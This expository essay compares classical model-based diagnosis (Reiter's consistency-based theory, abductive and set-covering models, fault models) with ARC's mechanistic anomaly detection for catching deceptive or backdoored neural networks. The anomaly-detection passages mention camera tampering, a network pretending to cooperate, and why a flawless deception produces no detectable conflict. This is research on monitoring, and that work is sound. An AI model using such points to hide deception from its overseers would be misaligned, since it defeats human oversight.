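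The calculation is simplest when the reasons are disjoint, meaning that only one operates at a time. Suppose the diamond appears safe in every trusted case, for one of three reasons:

- Reason 1, with probability 0.6, is that nobody tries to steal it.
- Reason 2, with probability 0.399, is that someone tries and the vault's defenses stop them.
- Reason 3, with probability 0.001, is that someone has tampered with the cameras.

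The owner doesn't know which of these reasons are bad, but is confident that the bad ones account for less than 1% of cases, so sets ε to 0.01. A plausibly good set of reasons must then explain at least 99% of the behavior.

| Reasons kept | Share explained on trusted data | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0.999 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.601 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | No |

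No single reason explains enough, so only the first two sets qualify. If the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe on a new input because of reason 2, both sets explain the prediction fully, since both contain that reason. The smallest share is 1, and the input passes. If the prediction is due to reason 3 instead, the set containing only reasons 1 and 2 explains none of it, so the smallest share is 0 and the rule flags the input.

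The result depends on ε. If the owner had set it to 0.0005, a plausibly good set would have to explain at least 0.9995 of the behavior. Only the full set does, so tampering would pass. If the owner had set ε to 0.45, reason 1 would be enough by itself, and the rule would flag every case in which the defenses had stopped a thief. With disjoint reasons and a single reason behind each output, the rule flags exactly those outputs whose reason has a probability of at most ε. (More precisely, the limit is ε times the total probability of the behavior, which here is 1.)

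The rule therefore doesn't distinguish rare bad reasons from rare good ones. Christiano gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion and the behavior has a billion equally important causes, all harmless. Each one fits within the limit, so the rule can drop whichever one produced the new output and flag an ordinary case. He suggests using a smaller ε, which requires cleaner data, or asking the AI for plans whose reasons for success are distributed more like those in the trusted data. A good defense that hardly ever occurred in the trusted data would cause a similar false alarm. Christiano suggests that a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help distinguish such a defense from tampering.

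The rule also has to restrict what counts as a sub-explanation. Choosing one should be like keeping some terms of a sum. If a sub-explanation could include or exclude inputs one by one, then for almost any new input, some sub-explanation would cover 99% of the trusted data but leave that input out, and the rule would flag nearly everything. Real explanations don't divide neatly into disjoint reasons, so whether they can meet this restriction depends on what an explanation is.

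### Two searches in opposite directions

Reiter's method stops assuming that components work normally only where this is needed to make the system description consistent with the observations. The ε rule, by contrast, drops as many mechanisms as ε permits, then checks whether the remaining ones still cover the behavior.

Without a limit, each search would give a useless answer. In the circuit, assuming that all five components are faulty is consistent with almost any reading, but Reiter's principle of parsimony excludes that diagnosis. In the vault, dropping every mechanism would leave every output unexplained, so the rule would flag every input. The requirement to explain at least 1 − ε of the behavior prevents this.

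The directions differ because the two users want different things. A repairer already knows that the device is faulty and wants to know which parts to check, so adding parts to a diagnosis without evidence against them would waste time. The vault's owner doesn't know whether anything is wrong. The owner could lose the diamond by trusting a bad plan, but may only have to choose another plan after rejecting a good one, and so has reason to assume the worst about which mechanisms are good.

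Reiter's conflicts depend on the readings, and a new measurement can replace every minimal diagnosis. Mechanistic anomaly detection, by contrast, uses a new input only to determine how much each plausibly good sub-explanation explains. Which sub-explanations are plausibly good depends only on π, ε and the trusted data, so in principle a program could list them before any new input arrived.

Despite these differences, the minimal sets determine the result in both methods. Under a weak fault model, adding a component to a diagnosis gives another diagnosis, so the minimal diagnoses determine all the others. Similarly, adding a reason to a plausibly good set leaves the set plausibly good, and if the reasons are disjoint, the addition can't reduce the share that the set explains. A program therefore needs to check only the minimal plausibly good sets. The vault example has only one, which consists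 of reasons 1 and 2.

Finding the worst case can still be hard if many reasons contribute to a single output. The program has to drop the reasons that together explain as much of the new output as possible, while keeping their total probability within ε. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of objects under a weight limit. Like finding a smallest hitting set, it is NP-hard.

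### Arguments that presume independence

The procedure assumes that someone has found π, but researchers don't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Requiring a mathematical proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large network make predicted diamonds stay in place. ARC's main candidate is a weaker kind of reasoning, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It proceeds step by step like a proof, but assumes that two quantities are independent when they have no known connection.

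The first example is about twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. We can revise this estimate if we learn of a connection. For example, every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30% in total.

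A revision can also reverse the conclusion. The same argument initially gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has missed a connection.

They also apply the idea to estimating how often a small logic circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. The circuit's last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two AND gates does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the two were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. But they share an input and are strongly correlated, so the true probability is 0.25. A better argument would account for the correlation from the shared input.

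The presumption of independence resembles Reiter's assumption that each component c is normal, written ¬AB(c). Both are defaults that hold until something overturns them, and both make the reasoning nonmonotonic. Reiter's logic withdraws the assumption when new observations of the device contradict it. In the logic circuit, the complete design, including the shared input, was available from the start, and the estimate changes when someone notices the connection, without any new fact or contradiction. The change is also a matter of degree, since a correlation can be weak or strong, whereas Reiter's logic either keeps ¬AB(c) or withdraws it.

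To make this kind of reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues propose a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It returns a default guess even when given no arguments, unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict without a proof. They list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six.

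Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate after reading a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator's guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the guess further from the truth. Someone could therefore mislead the estimator by choosing which valid arguments to show it.

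Mechanistic anomaly detection requires knowing why the circuit outputs 1, because it has to check whether the same reasons apply to the next input. Averaging the circuit's outputs on random inputs would be simpler, but it wouldn't reveal those reasons. If the circuit output 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, that would be strong evidence that it nearly always does. The result would be the same, however, if someone had scrambled the circuit's design beyond recognition without changing its outputs.

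For a neural network, one type of heuristic argument is *covariance propagation*. It describes each layer's activations by their averages and how they vary together, then uses the weights to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. The variation of the final output is then approximately a sum of terms from earlier layers. A sub-explanation could keep some of these terms and drop others, as the ε rule requires. When Christiano proposed the rule, ARC was trying to use it to detect backdoors in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variation on trusted data.

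Christiano also mentions an alternative called *causal scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behavior, then replace the activations it treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the behavior persists, the hypothesis passes. To detect anomalies, one could look for a hypothesis that passes on trusted data, then flag new inputs on which the same replacements change the output. This method tests an explanation by experiment and doesn't need a theory of heuristic arguments. Christiano expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties.

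### Citations of diagnosis and nonmonotonic logic

Christiano and colleagues describe their reasoning as "defeasible", a word that philosophers and logicians also use for nonmonotonic reasoning. But their discussion of related work and their references include nothing on nonmonotonic logic or model-based diagnosis. The related work they discuss concerns random models of the primes, interactive proofs and ways of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. They credit the presumption of independence to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who used it to argue that a conjecture in number theory is plausible.

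ARC's other publications show the same pattern. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), says there has been little other work on formalizing this kind of estimation and suggests that Tao's post may be the closest. Christiano's post on the vault refers to research on backdoors and causal scrubbing, but not to diagnosis. The related work in ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) concerns neural networks and estimation. The researchers may have known about the earlier research on diagnosis without citing it, but these publications provide no evidence that it influenced them.

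### The research program in 2026

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on three problems: defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for real networks. *Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that ARC adopted in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average behavior is to run it on random inputs. A *mechanistic* estimator works from the network's structure instead. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

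"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but an example shows the intended meaning. Suppose a simple argument implies that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it has no structural basis for extending the result to the others. To reach an estimate of 1, it needs an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

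The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects it to be in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network itself, and read by an algorithm. An explanation could satisfy the first version of the principle just by stating the average. ARC therefore changed the requirement so that the estimator has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Wu and colleagues have achieved part of this goal for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Their networks have random weights and receive random inputs. Their algorithm extends covariance propagation by also tracking more complicated statistical relationships among the activations. They proved that in wide networks of fixed depth, the algorithm can be faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width if the required error is small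 enough and the activation functions are polynomials.

The experiments used networks 4 to 256 units wide. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling with the same amount of computation by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% with about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would almost certainly miss such events.

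These results are for untrained networks. Training gives the weights structure, and the algorithm has no good guarantees for structured weights. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave this for future work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants to monitor training and record structure as it forms, because someone could in principle obfuscate a finished network so thoroughly that nothing useful could be learned from its weights. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

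The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. The author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. The ε rule is therefore still a proposal, and its worked examples assume a neat list of reasons that nobody can yet extract from a trained network.

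Christiano explains in *Returning to ARC* why he rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026. He still believes explaining a regularity would help developers train networks according to its causes, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main obstacle. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network was.

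The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* identifies a further difficulty. An explanation has limited room, and the obvious way to use it is to cover whatever affects the network's performance in training. But a network that is only pretending to cooperate may perform as well as an honest one, so the search would have to find an explanation that covers the pretense without also covering countless other details that don't affect performance. Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

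## Consistent with normal working, or explained by it

Consistency-based diagnosis requires only that a hypothesis not contradict the observations. *Abductive diagnosis*, which reasons from an effect back to a cause that would explain it, is stricter and requires the hypothesis to imply the observations. Mechanistic anomaly detection also requires an explanation, but it doesn't exactly match either standard.

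### Two definitions of a diagnosis

Let H be a hypothesis about the condition of each component. In earlier examples, OBS contained both the input settings and the output readings. Abductive diagnosis has to separate them, because no fault in an adder could explain why someone set input A to 3. The two definitions are then:

```
Consistency-based:  SD ∪ INPUTS ∪ READINGS ∪ H is consistent
Abductive:          SD ∪ INPUTS ∪ H is consistent and implies READINGS
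```

Both usually also require H to assume no more than it needs to.

The multiplier-adder circuit shows how much stricter the abductive definition is. The hypothesis that only A1 is broken is consistent with F=10 but doesn't imply it, because a broken A1 could output anything. Under a weak fault model, no other hypothesis implies F=10 either, so the circuit has no abductive diagnoses, although it has four minimal consistency-based ones. An abductive diagnosis requires additional hypotheses about what faulty parts do, such as "A1 is broken and outputs 10". *Model-Based Diagnosis* (Mozetič, 1992) describes SD in the abductive approach as a list of different modes of behavior that doesn't separate the normal ones from the abnormal ones.

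The two approaches also need knowledge in different forms. Poole, in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, explains that abductive diagnoses imply the observations, whereas in consistency-based diagnosis the observations imply that at least one of the diagnoses is true. An abductive program therefore needs rules that lead from causes to effects, and a consistency-based program needs rules that lead from observations to faults. Poole concludes that there is no single correct logical definition of diagnosis. The approaches also represent observations differently. If someone puts 4 into a device and 16 comes out, consistency-based diagnosis needs the statement "4 went in and 16 came out", and abductive diagnosis needs "if 4 goes in, 16 comes out". Poole informally surveyed people about which was more natural and got inconclusive results, though each person denied that the other view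 was sensible.

### A disease that can cause a symptom but need not

Lucas (1997), in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, gives a medical example in which the standards disagree. A simplified version has four rules:

```
influenza      → fever
fever          → thirst
influenza ∧ α  → muscle pain
sport          → muscle pain
```

In the example, influenza always causes fever but causes muscle pain only in some patients. The symbol α stands for whatever determines which patients get muscle pain. The example also treats sport as a disorder, since it can cause muscle pain. A patient is thirsty and has muscle pain.

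| Hypothesis | Consistent with both symptoms? | Implies thirst? | Implies muscle pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder | Yes | No | No |
| Sport | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influenza | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenza and α | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influenza and sport | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Influenza alone passes the consistency test but fails the abductive test, because a patient with influenza may or may not have muscle pain. The abductive diagnoses are influenza with α and influenza with sport.

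The hypothesis that the patient has no disorder also passes the consistency test. The rules specify what causes thirst and muscle pain but don't require these symptoms to have a cause, so a healthy patient can have both without contradicting the rules. A program that used these rules and preferred minimal diagnoses would conclude that the patient has no disorder.

Even when consistency-based diagnosis finds a fault, the fault may explain very little. Lucas imagines a model of an electrical device that includes its plug. If we assume the plug is out of its socket, the model no longer predicts anything that the readings could contradict, so "unplugged" counts as a diagnosis. This is absurd if the device was running, though badly, when someone took the readings. Kurt Konolige, another researcher on the logic of diagnosis, calls such diagnoses "excuses".

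But implication isn't enough for an explanation either. Finin and Morris (1988), in *Abductive Reasoning in Multiple Fault Diagnosis*, give the example of a car repair program with the rule that a knocking engine has bad timing. If implication were enough, the knocking would explain the bad timing, even though the bad timing causes the knocking. The statement "2 + 2 = 4, and the observation is true" would also explain any observation, because it implies the observation. Finin and Morris therefore require the rules in abductive reasoning to describe causes.

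### Covering the symptoms

One of the earliest formal theories of abductive diagnosis doesn't use logical implication at all. The *set-covering model* of James Reggia, Dana Nau and Pearl Wang consists of four sets:

- D contains the possible disorders.
- M contains the possible symptoms, which they call manifestations.
- C contains the pairs (d, m) for which disorder d can cause symptom m.
- M⁺ contains the symptoms that the patient actually has.

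A set of disorders is a *cover* if, for every symptom in M⁺, it includes at least one disorder that can cause that symptom. If we leave out the intermediate step of fever, influenza can cause both thirst and muscle pain, and sport can cause muscle pain. Influenza alone is then a cover, and the only minimal one. The model doesn't need α because a cover requires only that a disorder can cause the symptom, not that it must.

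Reiter showed that consistency-based diagnosis can produce the same answers. In this reconstruction, the components are the disorders, and a disorder is "normal" when it is absent. For the patient, the main rules are:

```
OBSERVED(thirst)       → PRESENT(influenza)
OBSERVED(muscle pain)  → PRESENT(influenza) ∨ PRESENT(sport)
DISORDER(d) ∧ ¬AB(d)   → ¬PRESENT(d)
```

The arrows now run from symptoms to causes, so the hypothesis that the patient has no disorder contradicts the observations. Each symptom produces a conflict, which is the set of all its possible causes. Here the conflicts are {influenza} and {influenza, sport}. A hitting set for these conflicts contains a possible cause of each symptom, so it is a cover. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses in this reconstruction are always exactly the minimal covers.

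The reversed rules are true only if the list of causes is complete. If a patient is thirsty because of a salty meal, the first rule is false. Poole finds it unfortunate that consistency-based diagnosis requires the knowledge base to state that the list is complete, since people usually know that it isn't. An abductive program doesn't need that statement, but anyone who treats its output as a list of all the possibilities assumes the same thing.

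The set-covering model is also less expressive than logic. Lucas (1998), in *Analysis of notions of diagnosis*, notes that the original version can't represent two disorders that together hide a symptom. For example, it can't represent a patient whose blood pressure is normal because one disorder raises it and another lowers it.

### A spectrum between the two standards

A diagnostician can also apply the abductive standard to some observations and the consistency standard to the others. Abduction had mostly used models of faults, and Console and Torasso (1990) extended it to partial models of correct behavior in *Integrating Models of Correct Behavior into Abductive Diagnosis*. They then generalized the definition and showed that many definitions of diagnosis lie on a continuum. In *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (1991), they compared these definitions by how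 restrictive they are and related restrictiveness to the completeness of the model.

Each definition on the spectrum specifies a set of observations, OBS⁺, that the hypothesis must imply. The hypothesis only has to be consistent with the other observations. With the four original rules for the patient, the minimal diagnosis is no disorder if OBS⁺ is empty and influenza if it contains only thirst. If OBS⁺ contains both symptoms, there are two minimal diagnoses, influenza with α and influenza with sport. It makes sense to include an observation in OBS⁺ if the model contains all its possible causes. If some causes are missing, requiring an explanation could eliminate the correct diagnosis.

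In *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, Theseider Dupré expresses the two standards in a form that also works for models that aren't written in logic. Let S be the set of values a hypothesis predicts for a quantity, and O the set of values the measurement allows. The prediction is consistent with the observation if S and O share at least one value. It implies the observation if every value in S is also in O.

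If a model always predicts exactly one value, the two standards agree, because a prediction that is consistent with the observation also implies it. Theseider Dupré calls such a model *fully predictive*. Models of digital circuits can be fully predictive, since each wire carries 0 or 1, but models of continuous quantities hardly ever are.

Poole's example of such a quantity is the voltage of a battery, which is between 1.2 and 1.6 volts when the battery works normally. If a meter reads 1.403 volts, the assumption that the battery is normal is consistent with the reading but implies only that the voltage is in that range. Poole solves the problem with a more specific hypothesis, that the battery is normal and is producing 1.403 volts. This implies the reading only because it includes the measured number, so a similar hypothesis would explain any other reading in the range equally well.

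### A successful deception produces no conflict

Reiter shows (Proposition 3.2) that if SD and OBS are consistent with the assumption that every component is normal, then the empty set is the only minimal diagnosis. He considers this the right result, since someone who has observed nothing wrong has no reason to suspect a component.

Suppose the vault's system description states that if the diamond stays in place and the cameras work, the images show a diamond. The images do show one. By Proposition 3.2, the only minimal diagnosis is that nothing is wrong. This is true even if a thief has left a perfect fake, because a completely successful deception causes no conflict. A clumsy thief might cause one, for example by leaving the fake at a slightly different angle.

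Poole describes two inverters in series, each of which should turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Given a 1, the pair outputs 1, as expected. Both inverters may have worked, with a 0 on the wire between them, or both may have failed, with a 1 on that wire. Reiter's principle of parsimony selects the first possibility. Poole contrasts this with the view of de Kleer and Williams, for whom a normal component is one that works correctly all the time, not just in this case. On their view, the empty diagnosis leaves open that any part could be faulty. This avoids false reassurance but doesn't help detect faults, because it applies equally to every device whose outputs look right.

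Requiring a diagnosis to imply the observations, rather than just be consistent with them, doesn't solve the problem if the outputs are the only observations. An abductive diagnosis may assume whatever would account for the observations, as long as the assumptions are consistent. Two working inverters imply an output of 1, and a diamond that stays in place implies an image of a diamond, so the hypothesis that everything is normal passes the abductive test too.

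Mechanistic anomaly detection also requires the normal explanation π to apply to what the network did on this particular input. The Alignment Research Center suggests a test case based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step according to fixed rules. One pattern of live cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid. The grid has two sensors, at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75), and a network predicts their readings. In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because one glider has traveled from the first sensor to the second.

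On a new input, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. The readings are the same as before and would follow from a single glider, so an abductive diagnosis could assume there was one. But if the network represents two gliders and none traveling between the sensors, π doesn't account for its prediction, so the detector should flag the input even though the output looks normal.

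Language models provide less artificial examples. A model might write a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly, and the text could be the same whether the model hasn't learned the answer or represents the character as not knowing it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is closer to abduction than to consistency checking, but it tests only one candidate explanation, the normal one. Poole points out that when nobody anticipated an observation, an abductive program finds no diagnosis, while a consistency-based program ignores the observation because it contradicts nothing. Finding no diagnosis is a limitation for someone who wants to repair a device, but mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input because it has no normal explanation.

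### Counting activations as observations

One could also argue that mechanistic anomaly detection is just consistency-based diagnosis with more measurements. Under Proposition 3.2, a deception goes undetected only if all the observations fit normal working, and so far the observations have included only outputs, not activations.

With the two inverters, someone could measure the wire between them. If both have failed, the wire's value is 1. Each inverter then received 1 and output 1, so neither can be working. The measurement produces two conflicts, and the empty set is no longer a diagnosis. Similarly, in the Game of Life, π implies that 100 steps after the first sensor detects the glider, the glider should be halfway to the second sensor, near (50, 50). If the network's activations represent that part of the grid as empty, they contradict π.

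This argument is correct if π makes definite predictions about the activations, but that condition is hard to meet. To meet it, π must at least describe the steps between input and output. An explanation of the average output and its variation might leave many individual activations unspecified, and no measurement of those activations could contradict it.

π must also rule out some of the values that an activation could take. In Theseider Dupré's terms, a contradiction requires S and O to have no value in common. If π gives only an activation's average and how much it typically varies, then S may contain every possible value, and an extreme reading is surprising but not inconsistent. π could instead specify a range. But if the range is too narrow, harmless inputs will contradict it, and if it is too wide, a deception may stay within it.

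π has to describe only the mechanisms that normally produce the behavior, and predict what the network would do if only those mechanisms mattered. An input can contradict such a prediction when some other mechanism affects the result. Using all the network's weights as the system description would give exact predictions, since the weights and the input together determine every activation. But that description could not reveal anomalies, because the network always computes exactly what its weights imply. Even a backdoor would fit it, since training has put the backdoor into the weights.

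### Coverage as a matter of degree

Suppose that f measures how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and that f averages 10 on trusted data. On a new input, f is also 10, so the output looks ordinary. But the activations represent a thief removing the diamond. Given those activations, the mechanisms in π produce only 4 of the 10, so something else must have produced the other 6.

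If π implied that f had to be 4, the actual value of 10 would contradict it. But π may give only an estimate. If the estimate is 4 and its typical error is 2, a value of 10 is three typical errors away, which is unlikely but possible. If f had been 5, the mechanisms in π would have covered 80% of it instead of 40%, and the difference would have been well within the typical error. Coverage falls gradually as f rises, but no value of f logically contradicts the estimate.

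The heuristic arguments that ARC hopes to use as explanations presume independence, so they give only estimates. A large error in an estimate might mean that a new mechanism is at work, but it might also come from a correlation among the normal mechanisms that the argument omits, and only a proof would rule that out.

Measurement error raises the same issue in ordinary diagnosis. Poole handles it by giving the voltmeter a maximum error. If the maximum is 0.01 volts, a reading of 1.7 contradicts the assumption that the battery is normal, because the true voltage must be at least 1.69, which is too high for a normal battery. But if the errors follow a bell curve, there is no maximum, and a reading of 1.7 from a normal battery is very improbable but still possible.

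A designer could restore contradictions by setting a threshold, such as counting an input as normal only if π covers at least 90% of the output. Coverage of 89% would then contradict the assumption that the input is normal. But the contradiction would come from the threshold, not from π, and the designer would have to choose the threshold by weighing missed deceptions against false alarms.

A threshold also doesn't restore the rest of Reiter's theory. Reiter shows that the theory works for many logics besides the one used in most of the paper, provided that every sentence is either true or false and that "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings. In any such logic, adding a component to a conflict gives another conflict. This can fail when conflicts depend on estimates. Suppose a set of mechanisms is a conflict if its combined estimate differs from the output by more than 3. If the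 output is 10 and one mechanism's estimate is 4, that mechanism is a conflict by itself. If adding a second mechanism raises the estimate to 9, the two together are not a conflict. The proof that minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts therefore fails, and a program can't keep only the minimal conflicts the way GDE does.

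## Fault models and faults nobody anticipated

Because a weak fault model leaves the behavior of broken parts entirely open, a program that uses one can notice faults that nobody foresaw.

Many early diagnostic programs relied on strong fault models. The programs predicted what a device would do for each known way its parts could fail, then looked for a match with the symptoms. De Kleer and Williams recount in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* that this method could narrow down the suspects very effectively, but only if someone had listed every way the parts could fail. If the list was incomplete, the programs could give wrong diagnoses, which led researchers to abandon fault models.

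A weak fault model doesn't need a list of possible faults. In the multiplier-adder circuit, M1 is a suspect whether the cause is a burnt-out transistor or a manufacturing defect no engineer has seen. But the program also can't use what people know about how things usually break. De Kleer and Williams note that it treats a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to become permanently lit, even when disconnected.

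### A lit bulb and a dead battery

*Process-Based Diagnosis* (Collins, 1993) describes an example that first appeared in *"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine* (Struss and Dressler, 1989). Battery B powers three bulbs, L1, L2 and L3, in parallel. L3 is lit, but L1 and L2 are dark. Anyone looking at the circuit would conclude that L1 and L2 have burned out.

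Suppose the description states that a working battery supplies voltage, and that a working bulb is lit if it has voltage and dark if it doesn't. To keep the example small, assume the wires are sound. There are four minimal conflicts:

- {B, L1} and {B, L2}, because a working battery would light a working bulb.
- {L3, L1} and {L3, L2}, because if L3 works, its light shows that there is voltage, which would also light the other bulbs.

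The minimal hitting sets are {L1, L2} and {B, L3}. In the second, the battery is dead and L3 is lit because of the way it is broken. This is absurd, but the description doesn't rule it out, because it allows a broken bulb to do anything. Parsimony doesn't help either, since both diagnoses are minimal and have two members.

Larger circuits have more diagnoses like this. Struss adds a starter motor and six wires to a similar circuit in a car. The headlights are lit, the rear lights are dark and the starter doesn't turn. The sensible diagnosis is that the rear lights and the starter are broken, but a weak fault model gives 21 other minimal diagnoses.

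Struss and Dressler's program, GDE+, adds fault models to GDE, along with an axiom for each component, called *physical negation*, that if the component isn't working, it must have one of its listed faults. Suppose the only fault listed for a bulb is that it never lights, and the only one listed for the battery is that it supplies no voltage. L3 is lit, so it doesn't have the listed fault and must be working. It must therefore have voltage, so the battery is working too. That leaves {L1, L2} as the only diagnosis.

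A proof that a component works is an *exoneration*. A weak fault model can't provide one because it doesn't limit how a broken component can behave, so the component could be broken whatever the readings are. But exoneration by physical negation is only as reliable as the list of faults. Struss imagines a car in which the wire from the battery has broken, and the wire to the headlights has also broken but is touching a source of power at the headlight end. The headlights would be lit with the battery disconnected. If the list doesn't include this kind of fault, the program may rule out the correct diagnosis.

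### Two inverters with two ways to fail

Fault models also change which sets of components count as diagnoses. In *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) show this with two inverters in series, I1 and I2. The input is 0, so I1 should output 1 and I2 should output 0, but the measured output is 1.

Without fault models, there are three diagnoses: {I1}, {I2} and {I1, I2}. Now suppose an inverter can fail in only two ways. Its output can be stuck at 0, or it can be shorted to the input, so the inverter passes on whatever it receives.

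| Broken inverters | What would have to happen | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| I1 only | I1 outputs 0, and I2 turns it into 1 | Yes, with either fault in I1 |
| I2 only | I1 outputs 1, and I2 passes it on | Yes, if I2 is shorted |
| I1 and I2 | I2 passes on a 1 that it received from I1 | No |

The last case is impossible because a broken I1 with an input of 0 outputs 0, whether it is stuck or shorted. {I1} is therefore a diagnosis, but its superset {I1, I2} is not. The minimal diagnoses are the same as before, but they no longer determine the other diagnoses.

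To describe such cases, de Kleer and colleagues broaden the idea of a conflict. Until now, a conflict has meant a claim that at least one component in a set is broken. In the broader sense, a conflict can also include claims that components work, such as "I1 works or I2 works", which the fault models and readings imply here. A conflict is *positive* if it contains only claims that components are broken.

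Every superset of a minimal diagnosis is a diagnosis exactly when all the minimal conflicts are positive. A positive conflict requires only that at least one of a set of components be broken, so breaking more components can't violate it. But if a conflict requires component I1 or I2 to work, breaking both violates it. A weak fault model guarantees that all the minimal conflicts are positive, so its minimal diagnoses are always enough to determine all the others.

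A description can lose this property without listing any faults. In Olivier Raiman's system TRIAL, a component counts as faulty only if it is giving a wrong output now. Suppose the pair of inverters receives 0 and outputs 0, as it should. If only one inverter were giving a wrong output, the final output would be wrong. Either both are faulty or neither is, so each inverter is what Raiman calls an alibi for the other.

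The same definition of a fault removes some diagnoses of the multiplier-adder circuit. With a weak fault model, {A1, M3} is a diagnosis, because a broken M3 may still output the correct value. Under the stricter definition, a faulty M3 must output something other than 6. A working A2 would add that to 6, so G couldn't be 12. The number of diagnoses falls from 27 to 18, but the four minimal ones stay the same.

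### Kernel diagnoses

De Kleer and colleagues introduce *kernel diagnoses* to represent all the diagnoses in such cases. A kernel diagnosis specifies that some components are broken and others work, and leaves the rest open. Every way of filling in the open ones must give a diagnosis. It also makes no unnecessary claims, so leaving any more components open would allow a combination that isn't a diagnosis.

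Without fault models, the kernel diagnoses for the two inverters are "I1 is broken" and "I2 is broken". With the two fault models, they become "I1 is broken and I2 works" and "I2 is broken and I1 works". The multiplier-adder circuit has six kernel diagnoses under Raiman's definition of a fault. In one of them, A1 is broken, A2, M2 and M3 work, and M1 may be either working or broken.

Every diagnosis is an extension of some kernel diagnosis, and if all the minimal conflicts are positive, the kernel diagnoses correspond one to one with the minimal diagnoses. In other cases, there can be far too many kernel diagnoses. Struss describes 17 components in a row, each of which should pass on a number unchanged but adds or subtracts 1 if it is broken. If 0 goes in and 1 comes out, the number of broken components must be odd, and any odd number is possible, so there are 65,536 diagnoses. Each is a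 kernel diagnosis, because changing the status of a single component would make the number of broken ones even. A repairer would want to see only the 17 in which one component is broken.

### Stating what cannot happen

*Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models* (Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl, 1990) proposes another way to exclude absurd diagnoses, which is to describe what is impossible instead of listing faults. For the bulbs, one axiom would be that no bulb, working or broken, is lit without voltage. Under the diagnosis {B, L3}, L1 works but is dark, so there is no voltage. L3 then can't be lit, but it is, so the diagnosis is excluded. The axiom still allows a bulb to break in ways that nobody has listed.

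Using impossibility axioms instead of fault models also makes some computations easier. Friedrich and colleagues consider descriptions written as Horn clauses, a restricted form of logical rule. For these descriptions, finding a first diagnosis can take exponential time with fault models but takes only polynomial time with impossibility axioms. Finding all the diagnoses takes exponential time in the worst case with either, though impossibility axioms are still more efficient.

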